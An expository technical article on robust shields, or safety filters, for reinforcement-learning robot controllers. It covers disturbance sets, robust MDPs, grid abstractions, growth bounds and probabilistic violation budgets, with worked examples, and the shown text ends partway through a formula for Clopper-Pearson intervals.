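# Robust shields for robots: guarantees that allow for disturbances and model error

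## Shields, model error and safety margins

A shield is a software component that checks every action a robot's control policy proposes while the robot is running. If an earlier analysis certifies the action as safe, the shield lets it through; if not, the shield blocks or replaces it. Engineers use shields mostly with policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Such a policy can drive or walk very well even when nobody can prove that it will never hit a wall, and during training it has to try actions whose consequences nobody has seen yet. Shielding leaves the policy unchanged and requires a proof only about the shield, which is far simpler and deals only with safety.

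*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, describes two ways to add a shield. A post-shield sits between the policy and the robot and replaces unsafe actions. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. Control engineers usually call a shield a safety filter, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac do in *The Safety Filter* (2023). The task policy does the robot's job, and the fallback policy takes over when the shield rejects an action. For a wheeled robot, the fallback may simply be full braking.

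A shield judges an action by using a model of how the robot moves to predict where the action leads. According to the survey, if the model wrongly marks a bad state as harmless, the shield will not keep the robot out of it. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to prove collision avoidance for a family of robot controllers. They note that such a proof shows that the model has no bugs, but not that it is realistic. Real robots differ from their models because wheels slip, batteries run down and people add payloads. In *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) report that when they put their safety controllers on actual vehicles, they found a delay between command and response that their simple models had left out.

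Small errors matter because a good shield interferes as little as possible, so it lets the robot go right up to the edge of what the model shows to be safe. A task policy that earns reward for speed may well learn to spend its time at that edge, where an error of a few centimetres can put the robot in an unsafe state.

The usual remedy is to compute the shield for a set of possible behaviours instead of the single behaviour that the nominal model predicts. The nominal model is the model or simulator without any allowance for error. The size of the allowance is the margin, and a shield with a margin is a robust shield. Its guarantee holds on the physical robot as long as the robot's behaviour stays inside the set.

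### The safety game

The standard way to set this up starts from one equation:

x′ = f(x, u, d), with d in D

Here x is the robot's current state (such as its position, speed and joint angles), u is the action, x′ is the state one time step later, and d is a disturbance. Nobody knows d in advance, but it always lies in a bounded set D, called the disturbance set. A disturbance can be an outside force, such as a gust of wind, or it can be model error. If the real motors deliver a little less force than the model predicts, d includes the difference, as if an outside force were pushing against the robot.

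*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds two sets that the rest of the theory needs. The failure set F contains the states the robot must never enter, such as a collision or a fall. The robust safe set contains every state from which some control strategy keeps the robot out of F forever, whatever disturbances from D occur. Some states are in neither set. For example, a robot that is ten centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s has not failed yet, but an ordinary brake cannot stop it in time.

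Oh and colleagues also point out that D defines the conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold. The guarantee doesn't apply if a push is stronger than anything in D. The designer specifies D to cover things like bounded external forces or model errors, as *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes. The mathematics takes D as given and doesn't determine how large it should be, though statistical methods can fit D to measured motion.

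The problem is called a game because the robot commits to u first, and then an imaginary opponent who knows u picks the worst d in D. Real disturbances such as wind don't react to the robot's choice in this way, but a strategy that is safe against the worst d is safe against every d in D. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about how likely each disturbance is.

A computer can find the robust safe set by elimination:

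1. Start with S₀, the set of all states outside F.
2. For each state in S₀, look for an action u such that f(x, u, d) lies in S₀ for every d in D. Remove the state if there is no such action. Call what remains S₁.
3. Do the same with S₁ to get S₂, and continue until a pass removes nothing.

The remaining states form the robust safe set, S*. In a state x of S*, the shield allows exactly those actions u for which f(x, u, d) is in S* for every d in D. At least one such action always exists, because otherwise the last pass would have removed x.

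A small example shows how the passes work. A robot is on a track of cells, with n free cells between it and a wall and a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can brake by one, hold its speed or speed up by one, within that range, and it then moves forward by its new speed. Whenever it moves, it may also slide one cell further, which is the disturbance. Braking is always the best choice near the wall, so only braking needs to be checked. The first pass removes the states in which even a braking robot may hit the wall in one step, which are speed 2 with fewer than two free cells and speed 3 with fewer than three. The second pass removes speed 3 with three or four free cells, because the robot survives the next step but may end up at speed 2 with zero or one free cell, and the first pass removed those states. The third pass removes nothing. The robot therefore needs five free cells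 at speed 3 and two at speed 2. If it never slid, it would need three and one.

Liu and colleagues explain that each Sₖ is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least k steps. They also show, under a mild convergence condition, that from any state outside the final set S*, the disturbances can force a failure in finitely many steps, whatever the robot does. The shield is therefore as permissive as the model and D allow. Stopping the computation early is unsafe because every intermediate set contains S* and is usually larger, so the result can certify states as safe even though the disturbances can force a failure from them.

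According to the survey, the elimination takes time linear in the size of the state graph for a finite model. Robots have continuous states, so the elimination may never finish, and the computing resources needed to represent the sets grow very quickly with the number of state variables. (The continuous-state counterpart of the elimination is the Isaacs equation, whose solution gives each state a worst-case safety value.) Much of the work on robust shields gets around these problems by using coarse grids, linear models, neural approximations, or checks of one manoeuvre at a time.

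A robust shield can instead use a barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. The shield limits how fast h can decrease by accepting an action only if h at the worst possible next state stays above a minimum that depends on its current value. The set where h is non-negative is often only part of the robust safe set, which makes the shield simpler to run but stricter than necessary.

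### Three ways to write error into the model

Disturbance inputs, the d in the equation above, are the most direct form. They suit errors with a hard physical limit and give an absolute guarantee, but they give the rarest disturbance in D the same weight as the most common one.

A milder guarantee is to keep the probability of failure under a limit. A shield can do this for a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with fixed probabilities. The survey's running example is a delivery drone on a grid of cells. When ordered to fly north, the drone reaches the next cell with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building. The guarantee is unreliable if p is wrong, and p is normally estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues,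 2026) shows that shields built on single best estimates of such probabilities can violate safety.

A robust MDP replaces each fixed probability with a set of possible values, most simply an interval. The tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives examples with intervals as wide as [0.1, 0.9]. The opponent from the safety game now picks the worst probabilities in the intervals instead of the worst push. Suppose an action has an estimated 4% probability of leading to a crash, the data are consistent with anything from 2% to 8%, and the limit is 5%. An ordinary shield allows the action because the estimate is below the limit, but a robust shield blocks it because the probability could be as high as 8%. If every interval is widened to [0, 1], the opponent can choose the outcome directly, and the robust MDP becomes the game with disturbance inputs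 again.

When errors share a cause, separate intervals allow combinations that cannot occur. In one of the tutorial's examples, a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and a second is always exactly twice the first. If the model uses two separate intervals, [0.1, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.8], the opponent can combine 0.4 with 0.2, even though the second probability must be 0.8 when the first is 0.4. A slippery floor similarly affects all of a robot's actions together, so a shield built without this link also guards against conditions that no floor could produce.

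The remaining form uses reachable sets. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time under every admissible disturbance. The shield can look ahead at runtime along one planned manoeuvre instead of computing S* beforehand. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the real one, and checks that the tube misses every obstacle. Allowing for more error makes the tube wider. Liu and colleagues handle their input delay in a similar way. They predict the state at the moment a command will take effect, compute an exact bound on how far disturbances can move the true state from the prediction, and shrink the allowed region by that bound, which is equivalent to widening the prediction.

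A tube of finite length gives no guarantee beyond its end, so these shields must end in a safe set. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), the backup controller respects all constraints for N steps under any admissible disturbance sequence and returns the system to a known safe set by step N, from which it can start again.

### Counting what a shield forbids

Shields have to be compared on permissiveness as well as safety, because even a shield that never lets the robot move is perfectly safe against a stationary wall. Permissiveness is how much freedom a shield leaves the task policy. Its opposite, conservatism, is the safe behaviour that a shield forbids because its margin or its computation is pessimistic.

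The simplest measure of how conservative a shield is uses the size of its safe set. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) treats conservativeness as the key measure of a safety filter and judges it mainly by that size, with the robust safe set as the theoretical maximum. A finer measure is based on actions. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) study controllers that offer a set of allowed actions in each state. They charge a penalty whenever the controller withholds an action and search for the controller with the lowest total. The penalties can differ, which makes sense because losing the only fast route matters more than losing one of several slow ones. Another way to compare two shields, without numbers, is to check whether one permits every course of events that the other permits,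 though this cannot rank them when each allows something the other forbids. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) describes both this comparison and the penalty method.

A paper that reports only the size of the safe set can understate how much a margin restricts the task policy, as the toy track shows. With zero to nine free cells and four speeds, the track has 40 states and 100 combinations of a state with an available action. If the robot never slides, 36 states are safe and the shield allows 76 combinations. With the slide in the model, 33 states are safe and the shield allows 61 combinations. Including the slide therefore removes a twelfth of the safe states but about a fifth of the allowed combinations. At speed 2 with four free cells, for instance, the robot is safe in both versions, but it has to brake when the model includes the slide.

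### A robot braking before a wall

A robot driving straight at a wall is a simple example of how permissiveness depends on the margin. The robot moves at 2 m/s, and braking reduces its speed by 2 m/s every second. It stops after one second, during which its average speed is 1 m/s, so it needs 1.0 m to stop. In general, a robot at speed v with braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a). The core of Mitsch and colleagues' proof for stationary obstacles is that the robot is safe as long as its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds this stopping distance.

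Now suppose a disturbance, such as a downhill slope or worn brake pads, reduces the robot's braking by up to D m/s². In the worst case it acts at full strength the whole time, so the net braking is a − D and the robot needs v²/(2(a − D)) metres to stop. Setting this distance to one metre gives the highest speed the shield can allow when the robot is one metre from the wall.

| Disturbance against the brakes (m/s²) | Distance needed at 2 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed 1 m from the wall (m/s) |
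|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 20.00 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | no distance suffices | 0 |

The robust safe set shrinks with every row. Each pass of the elimination procedure keeps a state only if one action works for every d in D. Adding disturbances to D can only make that test harder, so any state eliminated under a small D is also eliminated under a larger one that contains it. Enlarging D therefore can't make the safe set grow, for any robot or any shield of this kind.

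The added stopping distance also grows faster than the margin. The first 0.5 m/s² of margin adds 33 cm, the next 0.5 m/s² adds 67 cm, and the one after that adds two metres. A designer may barely notice the effect of doubling a small margin, but if the margin is already large, doubling it may mean that the robot no longer fits in the corridor.

Real controllers need a little more distance because they act at intervals. Mitsch and colleagues assume that the robot may accelerate for one whole control cycle before it can brake. For a robot with the same speed and brakes, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, their formula gives 1.42 m instead of 1.0 m. They express brake error as the share of the commanded braking that the robot is sure to get. Shares of 75% and 50% match the disturbances of 0.5 and 1 m/s² in the table. With these shares, the formula gives 1.82 m and 2.63 m,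 partly because weaker braking also increases the allowance for the control cycle.

Where an error enters the distance formula matters as much as its size. In the same family of proofs, an error in the robot's measured position is added to the required distance, so 10 cm of uncertainty adds 10 cm. An error in measured speed is squared along with the speed, so if the speedometer may read 0.2 m/s too low, the one-metre stop becomes 1.21 m. Only braking error appears in the denominator, so it is the only one of the three that can make the required distance infinite while the error itself is finite.

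At D = 2 m/s², the disturbance can cancel the brakes entirely, so a robot with any forward speed may eventually reach the wall. If the disturbance represents weak brakes, a parked robot is still safe, and the shield only allows it to stay parked. If the disturbance represents a push and D exceeds 2 m/s², the push can move even a parked robot into the wall. The elimination then removes every state, leaving no shield to deploy. For such cases, the survey recommends lowering the safety requirement if possible. The alternative is to check whether D needs to be that large.

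## A grid-based shield for a bouncing ball

To run the elimination procedure on continuous motion, engineers usually divide the state space into a grid of cells and play the safety game on the cells. The grid is an abstraction, a simpler model that should include every behaviour of the real system. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) computes a shield of this kind for a bouncing ball. The ball is a hybrid system, meaning it combines smooth motion with sudden jumps.

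The ball's state is its height and velocity. In flight, gravity changes the velocity by 9.81 m/s every second. At the floor, the ball reverses direction and loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball. A hit works only at a height of 4 m or more, and it sends the ball down at 4 m/s or faster. The player must keep the ball from going dead, which happens when it is within 1 cm of the floor and moving no faster than 1 m/s. The player loses one point per hit, so the task policy should hit as rarely as possible. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a policy without a shield, with a 1,000-point penalty for a dead ball. It used about 48 hits in two minutes but still wasn't safe.

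The random loss of speed is the physical disturbance. Peak height depends on the square of the speed, and the ball loses 28% of its height in the worst possible bounce. After three such bounces, a ball dropped from 8 m peaks at about 3 m, and the player can never reach it again. If the ball loses as little speed as possible at every bounce, it stays within reach until the twelfth. A shield that guards against the worst case must force a hit before the third bounce.

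### From states to cells

Each cell is a small rectangle of heights and velocities. At a cell size of 0.02, a cell covers 2 cm of height and 0.02 m/s of velocity, and the grid has about 900,000 cells. The computation then has three steps:

1. Mark every cell that contains a dead state as unsafe.
2. For each remaining cell and each action, list the successor cells. These are all the cells in which the ball can be 0.1 seconds later, from any starting state in the cell and with any possible bounce.
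3. Run the elimination on the cells, with these lists in place of exact next states.

At runtime, the shield looks up the cell that contains the ball's current state and allows the actions whose successors are all safe. Brorholt and colleagues prove that this shield is safe for the continuous system if the successor lists are complete. In the finished shield, most cells are either unsafe or allow both actions, and the shield forces a hit only in a small area.

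The second step, deciding whether one cell leads to another, is the hard one. For the ball, a computer can in principle decide this exactly, but it may take doubly exponential time. The equations for most robots need trigonometric functions, which make the question undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case. So in practice the lists are approximate.

### Rounding and physical disturbance

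Even with perfect lists, the shield is more conservative than the physics requires, because it doesn't use the ball's exact position within a cell. Take the cell with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 2.00 to 2.02 m/s. Flight is deterministic, so each state in this cell has exactly one successor. Together the successors form a patch with the same area as the cell, spanning heights from 5.151 to 5.173 m and velocities from 1.019 to 1.039 m/s, but it crosses grid lines in both directions and touches four cells. In the next step, the imaginary opponent may place the ball anywhere in those four cells, as if a gust of wind had moved it, and the same happens at every later step.

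This rounding error shrinks as the cells get smaller, but the physical disturbance does not. A ball that hits the floor at 10 m/s can rebound at any speed from 8.5 to 9.7 m/s. That range is 1.2 m/s wide however fine the grid is, and it spans 60 cells when the cell size is 0.02 m/s.

Rounding alone can leave a shield with no safe cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the middle. There is no disturbance, and a point that starts outside the obstacle never enters it. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, the elimination removes every cell, because each one contains some state whose successor lies in a cell already marked unsafe.

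A finer grid may solve this, but changing coordinates takes much less computation. If the grid uses angle and distance from the origin, the point always stays in the same ring of cells. No ring outside the obstacle leads into the obstacle, so the elimination removes nothing.

For the ball, the corresponding quantity is mechanical energy, 9.81p + v²/2 per kilogram, where p is the height and v the velocity. It changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes grid-based shields automatically. With height and velocity as coordinates, the tool used 1.43 million cells and took 218 seconds. With energy in place of height, it needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds. Coarser cells on the height-velocity grid gave a less permissive shield, or one that allowed no action anywhere.

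The edge of the grid can also make the shield more restrictive than necessary. A fast ball can leave the range of velocities that the grid covers, and the designer has to decide whether to treat that as safe. If the designer treats it as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, even though high speed is not dangerous.

### Simulated and enclosed successors

Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 method finds successors by simulation. The program picks evenly spaced points in a cell, simulates 0.1 seconds from each, and lists the cells in which the simulations end. With four points per dimension, this takes 16 simulations for each cell and action. For the bounce, the program can use the strongest damping instead of a random value, because the ball stops bouncing when it loses too much speed. This shortcut requires knowing which value is the worst.

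The 2025 tool handles models in which nobody has worked that out, so it repeats the simulation with random values. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare outcomes. They use 20 repetitions per point for their most random models, and an outcome with a probability of 1% has only an 18% chance of appearing in 20 tries.

Any simulation method can miss successors, so the resulting shield may allow unsafe actions. The alternative is to compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and list every cell it touches. Brorholt and colleagues did this with JuliaReach, a program for computing reachable sets. JuliaReach replaces the random bounce with the whole range of possible bounces and moves the set forward in small time steps. The lists include every cell the ball can reach, but because the set is always somewhat too large, they may also include some it can't.

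The table compares the two methods. "Samples" means sample points per dimension, and each test of a sampled shield consisted of a million simulated runs.

| Cell size | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 samples | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 samples | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 samples | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
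| 0.01 | 4 samples | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | starting state counted as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

At a cell size of 0.02, JuliaReach couldn't prove that any safe strategy existed, probably because its enlarged sets added to the effect of the rounding. At 0.01 it succeeded, but only with the smaller time step, and it took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points. The grid has 3.6 million cells at that size and there are two actions, so the program had to solve 7.2 million reachability problems at about 20 milliseconds each. The ball is an easy case for JuliaReach because its equations of motion are linear. The two finished shields are largely the same, but the one from JuliaReach is slightly more conservative.

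### What the two guarantees are worth

The JuliaReach shield is guaranteed, without testing, to keep the ball bouncing forever from any state in a safe cell, whichever actions the task policy ranks highest and however the bounces vary within their range.

The sampled shield comes with a test result instead. Brorholt and colleagues paired it with a policy that acts at random, because a trained policy might act too safely to test the shield. They report with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9999%. (A million runs without a failure support a limit closer to 99.9995%, the figure they give for their other examples.) This is strong evidence about runs like those in the test, but random actions aren't chosen to expose gaps in the shield. A policy that minimizes hits will delay each one for as long as the shield allows, so it will spend more time in the cells where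 a missing successor could make the run unsafe. The 2025 study also tested a policy trained to save hits. None of its 10,000 runs was unsafe, which puts the failure probability below about 0.05% per run.

It's a little surprising that the sampled shields work so well. Brorholt and colleagues checked their successor lists against 100 million random states. With three samples per dimension and a cell size of 1 or less, over 99% of the moves ended in a listed cell. At ten decisions per second, a 1% error rate would still mean about 12 unlisted moves in a two-minute run. These moves rarely cause harm, probably because an unlisted cell usually lies next to a listed one and is just as safe. The pessimism from rounding compensates for many of the sampling errors.

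In another of their examples, an electronic converter that raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts, the shield exists only because of such errors. At a cell size of 0.05, two samples per dimension produced a shield that passed the statistical test. With three or four samples, the program found no safe strategy from the starting state. Extra samples can only add successors, so a complete list of successors would also have left no shield on this grid. The two-sample shield worked well in the tests, but we can't infer from the game that it should.

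Both guarantees still depend on the model, so neither covers an old ball that loses 20% of its speed in a bounce.

The loss of performance also depends on when the shield is added. In a cruise-control example from Brorholt and colleagues, a policy trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912, while one that got the shield only after training had a cost of 11,371. A policy trained without the shield may learn a strategy that the shield then keeps interrupting.

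### Growth bounds

For systems with smooth equations of motion, there is a way to get complete successor lists with very little computation. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, first state what a list has to satisfy. A feedback refinement relation links each real state to the cell or cells that contain it, under two conditions:

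- If the abstraction offers an action in a cell, the real system can carry out that action in every state of the cell.
- If the action can take the real system from a state in the cell to some new state, every cell that contains the new state is on the successor list.

When both conditions hold, a controller that is correct on the grid is also correct on the real system, and it needs only the system's current cell as input. Older methods often required the exact state, which sensors can't supply. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that if every controller for the grid carries over in this way, both conditions hold.

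To build the lists, they use a growth bound, a formula for how far apart two motions can drift in one time step:

β(r, u) = e^(L(u)τ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(L(u)s) w ds

Here r contains the half-widths of the cell, τ is the length of the time step and u is the action. The vector w contains the largest error that the disturbance can cause in the rate of change of each state variable. The matrix L(u) limits how strongly each variable influences the rate of change of the others. The program runs a simulation from the centre of the cell without disturbance, draws a box with half-widths β around the end point, and lists every cell that the box touches. This takes one simulation per cell and action, fewer than the sampling method needs, and the list of reachable cells is complete.

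The first term is the pessimism caused by rounding, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. The second is the pessimism caused by the physical disturbance, which a finer grid does not reduce.

The flying ball makes a simple example. Height changes at the rate v and velocity changes at a constant rate, so L has a single non-zero entry, which is 1. Suppose that draughts can change the ball's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. For a time step of 0.1 seconds, the half-widths after one step are:

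- height: r₁ + 0.1 r₂ + 0.0025 m
- velocity: r₂ + 0.05 m/s

In the cell from the earlier example, both r₁ and r₂ are 0.01. Without draughts, the box has half-widths of 0.011 m and 0.01 m/s and touches the same four cells as before. With draughts, the half-widths are 0.0135 m and 0.06 m/s, and the box touches 14 cells, spanning two rows of heights and seven of velocities. Five sixths of the uncertainty in velocity then comes from the draughts, so a finer grid would hardly reduce it. If the cells were ten times as wide, two thirds of the uncertainty would come from rounding, and a finer grid would be worth the extra cells.

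The formula requires smooth equations, so it covers the ball's flight but not its bounce. A grid-based shield that covers both still needs another method for the bounce.

Rungger and Zamani's *SCOTS* turns the approach into a software tool and accounts for sensor error. If the measured state may be wrong by up to z, the tool adds z to the half-widths before applying the growth bound and again afterwards. It also rules out any action whose box extends beyond the grid. The Technical University of Munich's *Case Studies* include a SCOTS controller that runs on a real Khepera IV, a small wheeled robot.

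A growth bound can be valid and still too loose to be useful. Reissig and colleagues planned a route through a maze for a simulated vehicle, using a separate bound for each combination of speed and steering angle. The abstraction had 37.3 million transitions, and they solved the problem in under three seconds. When they replaced the separate bounds with a single one covering the worst speed and steering angle, the number of transitions rose by only 16%, to 43.3 million, but the problem no longer had a solution.

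Their other example, a landing manoeuvre for a DC-9 airliner, includes disturbances. The thrust may be off by 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by a quarter of a degree, and there are small measurement errors in speed, flight path and altitude. The grid has about 9.3 million cells and 20 commands, and the abstraction has 9.38 billion transitions, or roughly 50 possible successors for each cell and command. The computation took less than 12 minutes, but the aircraft model has only three state variables.

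### A robot that discovers its obstacles

All these shields require the designer to know the unsafe states in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building sees obstacles only when it gets near them, so its shield has to change as it drives. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses grids and feedback refinement relations to compute such shields.

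The simulated robot has three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. It sees a square 2 units wide, centred on itself. In each 0.1-second step, disturbances can shift its position by up to 0.01 in each direction and turn it by up to 0.02 radians. On the coarsest grid, the square has 400 position cells, and any combination of them may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations.

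Corsi and colleagues instead compute a separate shield in advance for each cell that could be blocked. When the robot sees several blocked cells, the program allows only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow. This may leave some states with no allowed action, so the program runs the elimination again on what remains. The result is exactly as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid, and the program finds it up to five times as fast.

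The robot can see only a square area, so the shield treats everything outside it as unsafe and permits only movements after which the robot can stay inside the square forever. When the robot moves and sees a new square, the new shield may permit no action from the robot's position. The robot then keeps using the old shield, which is safe because the obstacles don't move.

In the simulations the robot never collided with anything, but it sometimes got stuck, perhaps partly because of the grid. At its top speed of 0.4 units per second, the robot moves 0.04 units in one step, which is less than the width of a cell on any of the three grids that Corsi and colleagues tried. Most of the shield's margin allows for rounding to the grid. Even on the finest grid, with cells 0.06 units wide, rounding adds about 0.034 units to the half-width of the predicted position, while the disturbance adds 0.01.

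A finer grid would help, but the computing time rises quickly. The coarsest grid took just over 3 minutes to prepare, while the finest, with about four times as many cells, took 19 minutes. Updating the shield while the robot drives takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, but a step lasts only 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to keep using the old shield until the new one is ready.

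Halving the cell size multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the ball, which has two state variables, and by 8 for the wheeled robot, which has three. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has about 36 state variables, counting the positions and velocities of its joints and body. With only two cells per variable, its grid would have 69 billion cells.

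## Interval transition probabilities learned from samples

If every action a robot can take can lead to a fall, even once in a million steps, solving the safety game produces no shield. A shield that only limits the probability of a fall can still exist, but computing it requires estimates of the transition probabilities.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a robust shield from samples. They first try every action in every state of a simulator many times and put an interval around each transition probability. They then compute a shield for the resulting robust MDP and train a policy by reinforcement learning with the shield in place. The safety model has to be finite, so a robot with continuous states would first need a grid like the one for the bouncing ball.

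### Safety rules with memory

The method handles rules written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A formula in this logic describes a whole run instead of a single state. It is a safety formula if every run that breaks it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Never touch a wall" is a safety formula, but "eventually reach the charger" is not, because a robot that hasn't reached the charger yet may still do so.

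One test environment is a grid of 225 cells, some of which contain bombs or medics. A robot that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and still be with a medic one step later. The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it is following this rule, because a cell far from any medic is fine for an unhurt robot but not for one that hit a bomb nine steps ago.

A finite automaton supplies the missing memory. It reads the labels of each cell the robot visits, such as "bomb" or "medic", and enters a special state as soon as the run has irreversibly broken the rule. The automaton for this rule has 22 states. The program pairs each one with every cell, giving 4,950 combined states. A run now breaks the rule when it reaches certain combined states, so the problem is again to avoid a failure set.

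### The worst-case risk of each state

The opponent in a robust MDP, usually called the adversary, may pick different probabilities from the intervals each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. The probability of breaking the rule must stay at or below a limit p against every adversary.

To find out which states can meet the limit, the program computes a risk β(s) for each state s, using the robust Bellman operator:

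(Bβ)(s) = 1 if the rule is already broken in s, and otherwise

(Bβ)(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′)

Here P(s, a) is the set of all probability distributions over next states s′ that fit the intervals. The adversary chooses the distribution that maximizes the risk, and the policy chooses the action that minimizes it. If the program starts from zero risk everywhere outside the failure set and applies the operator repeatedly, β approaches the exact worst-case risk under the safest policy. The shield can also use a less exact β, as long as applying the operator doesn't increase it in any state, because any such β is an upper bound on the risk.

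Suppose a robot next to a pit moves east and ends up on clear ground, on the edge of the pit or in it. The risk of later falling in is zero from clear ground and 10% from the edge. The probability intervals are 80–95% for clear ground, 4–15% for the edge and 0.5–3% for the pit. The adversary assigns the pit its maximum of 3%, then the edge its maximum of 15%, which leaves 82% for clear ground. The worst-case risk of the move is 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 4.5%. Point estimates of 1.5% for the pit and 8.5% for the edge would give a risk of 2.35%.

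This calculation is easy because each state-action pair has a separate set of probabilities. If a common cause such as a slippery floor links the probabilities across states, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method.

### The violation budget

The shield can't decide which actions to allow from their individual risks alone, because small risks add up over a run. Suppose a robot has to get past two obstacles. At each one it can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a crash probability of up to 3%, and the limit for the whole run is 5%. Either shortcut is acceptable by itself, but together they carry a risk of up to 5.9%. The second shortcut is therefore acceptable only if the robot took the detour at the first obstacle.

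The shield tracks this with a violation budget y, the probability of breaking the rule that is still allowed from the current state. At the start, y equals p. At each step, the policy proposes an action, or a random mix of actions, and a new budget for every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least β for that state, since no policy can guarantee a lower probability of breaking the rule from there. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected new budget is at most y under the adversary's worst choice of probabilities.

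At the first obstacle, the robot has a risk budget of 5%. The shortcut uses 3 percentage points, and the other 2 are spread over the 97% of cases in which the robot survives, so the new budget is 0.02/0.97, or 2.06%. This is too little to take the second shortcut every time, but the policy may take it with a probability of 69% and the detour otherwise, which brings the total risk to 5%. If the robot takes the detour first, it keeps the full 5% and can take the second shortcut.

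A budget can also go up. If the robot next to the pit has a budget of 5%, moving east leaves half a percentage point to spare. The policy can assign all of it either to the edge, where the budget rises to 13.3%, or to clear ground, where the budget becomes 0.6%. The edge can have a budget above 5% because the robot reaches it at most 15% of the time.

The policy has to declare this split in advance because a shield that sees only the actual run cannot always allow every safe policy and block every unsafe one, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms is safe, but a policy that takes it in both always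 fails. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other, so it must either block some safe policy or let the unsafe one through. Heck and colleagues show that such a case exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

With a budget, the policy fixes each room's share before the robot enters either room. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

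The version that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested is stricter than the theory requires. Their policy picks two actions and the proportion in which to mix them. A fixed rule sets the new budgets by adding the same amount, the largest that y permits, to β in every next state. If the proposed mix is too risky even with nothing added to β, the shield replaces it with a safe choice computed in advance.

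### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem assumes that the safety model is finite and that β is at most p in the starting state. Under these assumptions, every policy that follows the shield breaks the rule with probability at most p, whatever the adversary does, and there is always at least one choice the shield accepts.

According to the optimality theorem, the shield gives up little or no reward beyond what the intervals require. For every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, the shield accepts a policy with almost the same expected reward, and the difference disappears when β is exact. This theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that β in the starting state is strictly below p, and that any information the safety model leaves out follows from the history of what it includes.

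The last condition holds in the Pacman test environment. The safety model there leaves out the coins, but Pacman's path determines which ones are gone. The condition doesn't seem to hold in a media-streaming example whose safety model leaves out the fill level of a data buffer, because packets enter and leave the buffer at random. The shield is still sound in that example, but the optimality theorem doesn't apply.

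For an unknown system, both results hold only if every interval contains the true probability. With an overall confidence of 95%, there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the limit p doesn't hold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the reward lost by not knowing the true probabilities approaches zero as the intervals shrink. For undiscounted rewards, however, the general formula for one term in their bound grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound is little help in deciding how many samples to take.

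### From counts to intervals

The intervals come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If an outcome occurred k times in N trials, the interval runs from

Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1) to Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k)

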